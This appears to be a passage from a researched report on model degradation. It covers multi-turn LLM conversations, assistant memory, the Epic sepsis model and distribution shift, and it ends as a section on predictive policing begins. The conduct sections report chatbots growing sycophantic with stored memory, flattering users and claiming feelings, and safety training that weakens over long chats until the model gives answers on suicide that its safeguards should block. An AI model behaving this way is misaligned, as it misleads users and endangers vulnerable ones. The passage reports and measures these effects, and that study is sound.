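Adding details is the closest equivalent to the original experiment. When the user did this, GPT-5.5 scored 3 to 6 points lower on three of the four tasks, but each task had only 50 to 200 problems, so differences of that size could be chance. On the fourth task, web research, its score fell 19 points to 46 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 scored 57 per cent when the user added details, revised others and also changed the task, which ought to be harder.

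Changing the task was more damaging, at least in mathematics and database queries. Some older models in the study scored zero on repairing software, but several of them had run out of allowed steps, so those zeros are poor evidence of forgetting.

Giving models retrieved documents does not remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested models this way, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest on both complete and split questions, but it still scored 5.4 points lower on average when the questions were split.

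Tests with real follow-up questions produce larger drops. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions that patients asked in sequence. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, while Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the third. These drops are harder to interpret because a follow-up may be more difficult than the question before it, whereas in the experiments with split instructions the task stays the same.

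Together, the repeats suggest that splitting a short, well-defined task now modestly reduces the best models' performance. The reduction is greater when the user changes direction or the task is already difficult.

### Three ways to lose a detail

A detail can be missing from an answer because the model never received it. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to drop old messages or replace them with a summary. Software can also remove text well before the window is full, as in the Claude Code fault that deleted earlier reasoning. Missing text does not explain the results of Laban and colleagues, because their conversations fit well within what the models could take in. All stayed below 20,000 tokens, and most were below 8,000.

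The text can also be available to the model but have too little influence on its answer. In the summarising task, the simulated user supplied new documents with each message, and the models' citations showed which documents they used. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20 per cent of citations were to documents from that message, 13 per cent to those from the first, and only 8 per cent each to those from the second and third. Models also tended to exceed the 300-word limit, though they mostly stayed within it when they received everything at once.

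A test that developers often use for long contexts is easier than real tasks, according to Chroma, a company that sells a database for retrieving text. Developers hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. Models usually do well, which has created the impression that the problem is largely solved. Performance drops considerably if the question and the hidden sentence share no words, or if the model has to notice that something is missing. Chroma has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its product is an alternative to giving models very long texts, but the citation pattern also supports it.

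Even a very small chance of overlooking each detail becomes serious when a task depends on many of them. Suppose a project has 100 requirements, and the model takes each one into account with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that it takes all of them into account is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The model misses one of the 100 requirements on average, and 63 per cent of the finished projects have at least one missing. To meet all 100 in nine projects out of ten, it would need to meet each one with a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

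Details tend to get lost together, so treating them as independent is a simplification. A summary may omit a whole message containing ten requirements, or the model may neglect everything from the middle of the conversation. If the model always kept either all 100 details or none, the chance of keeping them all would be 99 per cent instead of 37. Real conversations fall between these figures. The probability also differs from detail to detail, since a model is more likely to use something the user has just repeated than something mentioned once an hour ago.

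Finally, a model can go wrong by following its own mistakes, as Llama did with the pastries, because everything it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing all of the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the last answer again. If its own errors were the main problem, its scores should have risen sharply.

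Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average over 2,973 conversations, or about 15 per cent of the average gap between complete and split instructions. They rose by 22.3 points on commands to other software but fell by 13.3 points on programming, where earlier replies presumably contained useful work. On the tasks with pass-or-fail scoring, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

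Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. Some of these improvements may be due to chance rather than the removal of a bad reply, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and running a model again can change its answer. When they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. A stricter comparison on one model, Qwen3-14B, still found that replacing replies helped more than rerunning the conversation unchanged. Following earlier mistakes is therefore a real cause, but probably not the largest one on average.

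Another test by Laban and colleagues supports this. At the end of a failed conversation, the simulated user told the model that its answers had been wrong and listed all the requirements again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. Gathering the scattered details in one place recovered more than half of the loss. The rest must come from what was already in the conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Repeating all the earlier details with each new message raised the score only to 65.3.

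Training can reduce the problem. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation. It did better than models trained on full histories, even when it had the full history. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes small open-weight models that learned from their own answers to complete instructions, which largely closed the gap. Both results suggest that models use conversations poorly partly because developers train them mostly on complete requests. Neither shows that the same training would work as well on the largest models.

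For now, Laban and colleagues advise users to start again when a conversation goes wrong. Users can ask the model to collect all the requirements in one instruction, then check that instruction themselves and paste it into a new chat.

### Changes in conduct

A long conversation can affect how a model treats the user as well as what it remembers. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training could "degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The training does not change during the conversation, but it can have less influence on the answers as the conversation gets longer.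 OpenAI did not publish figures on how often this happened.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of behaviour. They wrote rules against behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, such as flattering the user, claiming to have feelings, or not saying it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person. They tested models on messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT. Most of the tests used only an opening message, but they also tested 16 models on 229 conversations with two to five user messages.

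Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, had the best results on both tests, breaking the rules in 13.8 per cent of the checks on opening messages and 20.1 per cent of the checks on longer conversations. GPT-6 Astra broke them in 19.2 and 24.0 per cent. All 15 models given both tests broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages.

The scoring alone could explain why the models failed more checks in the longer test. There, a model failed a check if any one of its replies broke the rule, so it had more chances to fail. If Grok had a constant 13.8 per cent chance of failing with each reply, independently of the others, it would fail 26 per cent of checks after only two replies (1 − 0.862²), which is more than it actually failed. The two tests used different checks, so the comparison is rough, but it means the increase is not evidence that the models behaved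 worse as the conversations went on. Huang and colleagues also picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not, and the tested models saw ChatGPT's earlier replies instead of their own.

The models' ranking is more informative, because the extra chances applied to all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place on opening messages to eleventh on conversations, and Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to fourteenth, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech much more often. What came earlier in a conversation therefore seems to affect some models' behavior more than others'.

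*DelusionEval* provides more direct evidence, since models in that test discouraged self-harm less often when they also received hundreds of earlier messages. But in the *LLM Spirals of Delusion* audit, GPT-5 referred users to outside help more often as a conversation continued. Developers can evidently train a model to become more careful over a conversation if they test for it.

### Notes about a user who moves

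Starting a new chat clears away a confused conversation, but an assistant with stored memory keeps its notes about the user across chats. Saving and using these notes takes several steps, and each can fail in a different way.

Suppose Maria tells an assistant in March that she lives in Leeds and needs a dentist who is good with nervous patients. In September she moves to Lisbon. In November she asks the assistant to find her a dentist nearby.

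The software first has to extract the facts worth keeping. This is easy in March, when Maria states where she lives. In September she may not say that she has moved, and only ask for help with a letter to her new landlord in Lisbon. A program that saves only explicit statements will miss the move. Letting it infer more freely will fix this, but it might then also record Rome as her home after she plans a holiday there.

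The software then has to update its existing notes. If it simply adds "lives in Lisbon", it has two contradictory notes. Overwriting the old note resolves the contradiction, but then the software can't help when Maria later needs her former address for a tax form. A safer method is to keep both notes with dates and mark the older one as no longer true. To do this, the software has to recognise that the two notes are about the same thing, which is harder if one mentions a home and the other a landlord.

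The software usually can't insert every note it has saved, so it searches for notes that resemble the current request. In November, Maria asks about a dentist. The closest match is the March note about a dentist in Leeds, while the note about her landlord in Lisbon has little in common with her question. The software may therefore retrieve the outdated note and leave out the correct one, even though it extracted and stored both properly.

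The model can also misuse the right notes. It may mention Lisbon in answers where the city is irrelevant, or receive both cities and choose the wrong one. Maria couldn't distinguish a wrong choice from the earlier failures, because each would give her a confident recommendation for a dentist in Leeds. A mistake in a stored note also lasts longer than one in a conversation, because it can affect every new chat until she finds and deletes the note.

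### Scores on memory tests

The standard test of memory across conversations is *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It has 500 questions about long histories of a user's conversations with an assistant. Some ask for a single fact, while others require the system to combine several conversations, work out when something happened, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, such as where the user lives, or recognise that the user never provided the answer. In the original tests, commercial assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30 per cent of their accuracy when they had to remember information over many conversations.

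Scores have since risen a great deal. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system that organises notes into facts, experiences and beliefs. A small open-weight model scored 83.6 per cent with this system, compared with 39 per cent when it was given the full history. A larger model using the system scored 91.4 per cent, which means it got 43 of the 500 questions wrong. The system's developers reported these figures themselves.

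*HaluMem* (2025) tests extraction, updating and answering separately, because a single score cannot show which step failed. It found that memory systems invented or distorted facts while extracting and updating notes, and that these errors carried over into the answers. A better model for the final answer would not correct these errors, because it would be working from false notes.

Newer tests also cover more than recall of what the user said. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether an assistant can adapt to preferences that users reveal only indirectly, and leading models chose the right response in 37 to 48 per cent of cases. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well personal agents, which carry out tasks for a particular user, rely on evidence from the user's history as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 handled the evidence properly in all three states in 76 of 100 cases. Its overall decline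 was 3.4 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 43 and 100 per cent for the five open-weight models. Good memory seems to depend much more on the model than the high scores on *LongMemEval* suggest, although these are different tests and GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both date from 2025.

### Stored memory and agreement with the user

An assistant that remembers a user well may become more inclined to agree with them. OpenAI had seen signs of this in GPT-4o, but no evidence of a general effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested for a general effect by collecting two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and comparing models' answers with and without those conversations as context.

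Most models agreed with users more when they had the users' conversations as background. The effect was strongest when the software condensed the conversations into a profile of the user, which is similar to what stored memory does. With this profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophantic agreement rose by 45 per cent. Models also reflected users' political views more, but only when they could infer those views from the conversations.

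A profile could have this effect because it gives the model information about what the user would like to hear. That can't be the whole explanation, because some models also became more agreeable when the researchers gave them artificial conversations unrelated to the user. The increase was 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Part of the effect may therefore come from having any earlier conversation in the context, in which case deleting personal notes would only partly remove it. The study had 38 participants and used models from 2025, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for today's assistants. But an assistant's memory is rarely empty for regular users, so a developer who tests for sycophancy only with an empty memory could easily miss the problem.

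## The Epic sepsis model and the loss of accuracy when conditions change

Researchers often use the Epic sepsis model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, as an example of how an unchanged model can lose accuracy when conditions change. The model produced far more alerts when the coronavirus pandemic began, but it had performed poorly before then for other reasons, which complicates the example.

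Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the body's own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and doctors find it hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. Epic Systems sells electronic record software, which 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 the company released a sepsis prediction model as part of this software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

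The original model was a logistic regression. It multiplies items in the patient's record, such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and medication orders, by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software repeats this about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. The company developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

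### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran the first large independent test of the model, at the University of Michigan's hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, the threshold the hospital used. The following table is calculated from their published counts.

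| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It produced an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays, but only 12 per cent of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had re-examined patients at every high score, they would have needed 109 examinations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. Staff who receive so many false alarms tend to start ignoring them, which is known as alert fatigue.

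The alerts also gave doctors little new information. The model flagged a patient who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 cases. Among the 1,709 patients it missed, 60 per cent got timely antibiotics anyway.

Researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare models without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

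### What the developer had measured

Much of this gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

The timing matters because the model uses medication orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and the model appears to predict what the doctor already suspects. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, using each patient's highest score from different parts of the stay.

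| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital looks excellent, poor or useless depending on which scores are counted. The last row probably understates the model's accuracy, because patients without sepsis had much longer to reach a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay for other patients was 86 hours. Even so, much of the model's apparent accuracy clearly came from decisions that clinicians had already made.

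Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The complaint about the threshold is weak because the researchers' threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, a higher one would have missed more than the 67 per cent of cases missed at six, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

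Epic had better evidence that the alerts could help in practice. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Researchers at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that patients got antibiotics sooner when staff received the alerts, according to Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. These results do not show that the model predicts sepsis well, and they are compatible with the Michigan results because alerts may speed up treatment even if they are often wrong.

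Epic and the Michigan team measured different things at different hospitals, so none of this is evidence that the model got worse over time.

### The alerts of spring 2020

The pandemic changed how the model behaved. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that there were too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examines whether other hospitals had the same problem. It counts alerts in four health systems, at a threshold of 6 and with at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

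| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent in the six weeks around the first Covid-19 case, while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That would raise the share of patients with an alert but not the total number of alerts, so the new patients must have been setting off many of them.

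Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the Michigan alerts as spurious. They say the hospital's clinical AI committee, which Singh chaired, switched the model off because the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Their account is plausible, but the study of 24 hospitals did not test whether the alerts were accurate. More than a quarter of COVID-19 patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. An alert could therefore correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt staff to follow a procedure designed for bacterial infections.

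### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe such changes with two variables. Let *x* be everything the model receives about a patient, such as temperature and laboratory results, and let *y* be whether the patient develops sepsis. The distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and there are two ways to split it into factors:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

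P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

In the first line, P(*x*) is the mix of patients, and P(*y* | *x*) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with given readings. In the second, P(*y*) is how common sepsis is overall, and P(*x* | *y*) is what the records of patients with and without sepsis typically look like.

Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, a city hospital that takes over rural practices may start to admit older patients, though an 80-year-old with given readings is at the same risk as before. The model's predictions can remain correct for each patient, but they often get worse because many patients are now of a kind that was rare in its training data.

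Label shift is a change in P(*y*) while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Influenza is much more common in winter than in summer, but its symptoms are about the same in both seasons.

With concept drift, the relationship P(*y* | *x*) changes. In 2019, a high fever and fast breathing in a hospital patient were a fairly good sign of bacterial infection. By April 2020, the same readings often meant COVID-19. Changes in how hospitals record diagnoses can also cause concept drift. Finlayson and colleagues note that when US insurers paid more for sepsis than for other causes of death, hospitals recorded more sepsis, so the same patient became more likely to receive that diagnosis.

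These definitions overlap, because when a disease becomes rarer, the risk for a patient with given readings usually falls too. The risk score in the earlier example of 100 patients had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. Suppose those two figures stay fixed while the illness becomes rarer. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | 10% fall ill | 2% fall ill |
|---|---|---|
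| Patients who fall ill | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts (10% of the others) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

The unchanged model recognises ill and healthy patients as well as before, but a nurse who answered two alerts to find one ill patient now has to answer seven. Measuring overall accuracy would not reveal this, because it rises slightly, from 89 to 89.8 per cent. Healthy patients are easier for this model to classify, and there are now more of them.

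Real events usually involve more than one type of shift. In spring 2020, the mix of patients changed, as did the frequency of bacterial sepsis and the probability that a patient with a fever had it. A hospital can observe a change in its patient mix within days, but it can detect the other two changes only once it knows which patients had sepsis.

### Moving to a new hospital

*Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) distinguishes institutional shift, which is a difference between hospitals, from operational shift, which is a change over time within one hospital. Both look like a loss of accuracy, but most of the evidence against the Epic model concerns institutional shift.

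The original model's performance varied among nine hospitals in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model's sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7 per cent at two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023.

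Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

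The largest independent test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
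|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at all four sites, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also stayed fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. Part of this performance could be an artefact, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the sites introduced the new version, so the effect was probably small.

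The differences between the sites are large even after tuning. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 per cent of its cases. The rate of sepsis alone does not explain the pattern, since MetroHealth had the lowest rate but a larger share of correct alerts than Michigan. The model did best where most patients with sepsis already had it when they arrived at the emergency department, and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients had more complicated illnesses.

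The headline figures also exclude patients whom the model could not score. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable result in the first hour, and at Michigan 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had a blood count. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent.

Scoring whole hospital stays can overstate the model's accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also tested the new version and reported an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted. The share of correct alerts was 14.5 per cent by patient and about 4 per cent by prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse deciding whether to act on an alert needs the per-prediction figures.

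### Getting older at the same hospital

The original model was weak at Michigan from the start, with an AUC of 0.63 in 2018 and 2019, but there is no sign that it got worse over the next five years. It kept producing scores in the background after Michigan introduced the new version in November 2024, and its AUC was at least 0.65 at every site in the 2026 study, including Michigan. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

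A reconstruction of the model shows how its accuracy could nevertheless decay. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues could not get Epic's model, so they built new ones from its published list of inputs. They trained these on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on later patients. For comparison, they built models that used only age and six vital signs, the same inputs as a product from the company Dascena. The table gives the AUC.

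| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Vital signs and age, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

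In October 2015 the hospital switched from ICD-9, an international system of diagnosis codes, to its successor, ICD-10. The new codes were not in the models' training data, so the models could no longer use diagnosis codes to identify patients with diabetes or kidney disease. The neural network kept most of its accuracy without the codes.

Yang and colleagues call the switch a major cause of the decline in the models with Epic's inputs. This is true of the neural network, but the logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. Epic's original model was also a logistic regression, so that smaller, more gradual loss is the better guide to how Epic's model might have declined.

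Staff also took fewer samples for bacterial tests in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. Because the definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors take samples, some of this shift may reflect new routines rather than a change in the illness.

### How common decay is

The most quoted figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which reported that models got worse with time in 91 per cent of cases. The study covered 128 combinations of 32 datasets and four standard types of model. Each simulated deployment trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from some time later. The study then divided the later error by the error at the start, so a result of 2 means that the error had doubled.

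Some models failed suddenly. A neural network was accurate on weather data from Basel for about a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data throughout. Other models had errors that rose and fell with the seasons, even for predictions as short-term as the next patient's waiting time.

The 91 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often models decay in general. It includes any pattern of degradation, mild or severe, and the datasets are far from independent. Fifteen concern flight delays at US airports, eleven concern share prices, and none concerns predicting illness.

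Vela and colleagues also found that some models stayed accurate while the data drifted and others failed on data that looked stable, so visible drift is a bad guide to which models will fail. They argue from this that ageing is separate from drift in the data. But a model with fixed weights has the same expected error at any date if P(*x*, *y*) stays the same, so something in the data must have changed when its error grows. The researchers had excluded only datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity the model predicted, so other changes could have remained.

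The benchmark *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) has a similar limitation. It trained models on older data and tested them on unseen examples from the same years and on examples from later years. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for deaths, where it gives the AUC multiplied by 100.

| Task | Same years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 |
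| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Category of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20 per cent across the methods they tried, though the figures in their table give an average of about 15 per cent for ordinary training. They chose datasets on which performance dropped substantially, because they wanted to test methods that might prevent this. The benchmark therefore shows how large a drop can be without measuring how often drops occur. The yearbook task also covers an unusually long period, with training photos from 1930 to 1969 and test photos from as late as 2013.

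*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) gives a better estimate for medicine, because its tasks were not selected for showing a decline. It tested 242 health outcomes for shifts between 2015 and 2020, which gave 1,010 separate tasks. Only 9.7 per cent of the tasks had a shift across the whole population, but 93 per cent had one in some subgroup of patients. An algorithm that searches many subgroups is likely to find a shift in most tasks, and a detectable shift may be too small to matter to a doctor. Still, a model can remain accurate on average while becoming less accurate for some patients.

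Several recent clinical studies found that models lost little accuracy over time. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained ten models to predict deaths in intensive care, each on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, all the models declined, but slowly, and the model that performed best at the start was still the best at the end.

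Results can differ even within one service. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* describes two models for the same online treatment. The model that predicted which patients would finish still ranked them about as well in later years, but the one that predicted early dropout had become worse.

Mild loss of accuracy is therefore common, but a collapse like the Boston neural network's usually has an identifiable cause, such as new codes or a new disease. Models that rely on physical measurements seem to stay accurate longer than those that rely on how staff record and order things, though the direct comparison comes from a single hospital.

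### Recalibration

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give the wrong probabilities. The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent fall ill.

A model's calibration often fails before its ability to rank people by risk. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model, built on survey data from 2016, that predicted which adults had severe tooth loss. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, so it still ranked adults by risk almost as well. But it now overestimated the overall risk, with only 79 actual cases for every 100 it predicted.

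Recalibration corrects the probabilities without changing the rest of the model. The simplest form adds a constant to every score before the software converts it into a probability, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. In the example with 1,000 patients, the odds of illness before seeing any alert fell from 1:9 to 1:49, so the factor is:

(1/49) ÷ (1/9) = 9/49 ≈ 0.18

A patient whose old risk was 47 per cent had odds of 8:9. Multiplying these odds by 9/49 gives 8:49, or a risk of 14 per cent, the figure in the table. A risk of 80 per cent falls to 42 per cent, and a risk of 10 per cent falls to 2 per cent. The patients' ranking by risk stays the same, so the AUC does not change.

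Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor requires estimating only one number, so it takes little effort and few recent cases. It works well for label shift. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information* suggests it for a psychiatric service in which some kinds of care had become more or less common, but adds that the service would have to test whether it was enough. The adjustment cannot correct concept drift, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients. If fever no longer indicates bacterial sepsis, the model will still rank feverish patients too high.

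A hospital also has to reconsider its alert threshold afterwards. If it sends an alert at a risk of 30 per cent, the patient whose estimated risk fell from 47 to 14 per cent no longer triggers one. The hospital may want fewer alerts, but it will also miss more of the patients who do fall ill.

### Retraining and its risks

Retraining refits the model's weights to newer data, so the model can learn that fever now indicates something different or that a new code stands for diabetes. According to Vela and colleagues, a hospital needs a signal that retraining is due, a reliable procedure, and constant access to recent cases with known outcomes. Those cases are often the hardest to get, because someone has to establish which patients had the disease.

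Giving recent data more influence can make a model less accurate. Yao and colleagues compared training on all the older years at once with fine-tuning on one period after another, which gives the most recent years more influence. Fine-tuning raised later accuracy on research papers from 45.9 to 50.3 per cent, but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1 to 44.3 per cent. It also lowered the AUC for predicting hospital deaths from 0.73 to 0.63. A model that adapts to recent examples can lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

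A model trained only on a short recent period can also miss regular patterns. When Vela and colleagues trained a weather model on three months of data instead of a full year, its errors followed the seasons more strongly and had higher peaks. In Hong Kong, the best training year for predicting deaths in 2018 was 2013, not 2017, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Retraining can do the most harm when the recent data come from an exceptional period or have wrong labels. A hospital that retrained its sepsis model in May 2020 would have fitted it to data from wards with hardly any planned-surgery patients, just before those patients returned. If hospitals record more sepsis because insurers pay more for it, a retrained model learns the billing habits along with the illness. Like an updated language model, the new version may also fail on cases the old one got right, so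 the hospital has to test it again.

Both repairs need data on recent outcomes, and in April 2020 Michigan had less than a month of it. Finlayson and colleagues include temporary deactivation among the remedies for unexpected events. Switching off an alert delays treatment for some patients, but the harm at Michigan was probably small. In 2018 and 2019, cases that the model flagged and staff had not treated in time made up only 7 per cent of all sepsis cases. The hospital later turned the alerts back on and kept using the original model until the new version replaced it in 2024.

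## Predictive policing and predictions that alter later data

The sepsis models lost accuracy because diseases, codes and hospital routines changed. A model's predictions can also change its later training data, because people act on the predictions and the results are added to the records. Predictive policing is the best-known example. Some predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen, and some forecasts who will commit them.

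Residents report some crimes to the police, and officers discover others on patrol. Burglary victims often call the police regardless of where officers patrol, but drug possession rarely enters the records unless an officer finds it. If software sends officers to the places with the most recorded crime, they will discover more crime there, and the new records will make those places look even worse.

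### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest US predictive policing vendors. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Each crime temporarily raises the predicted rate at its location, somewhat as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

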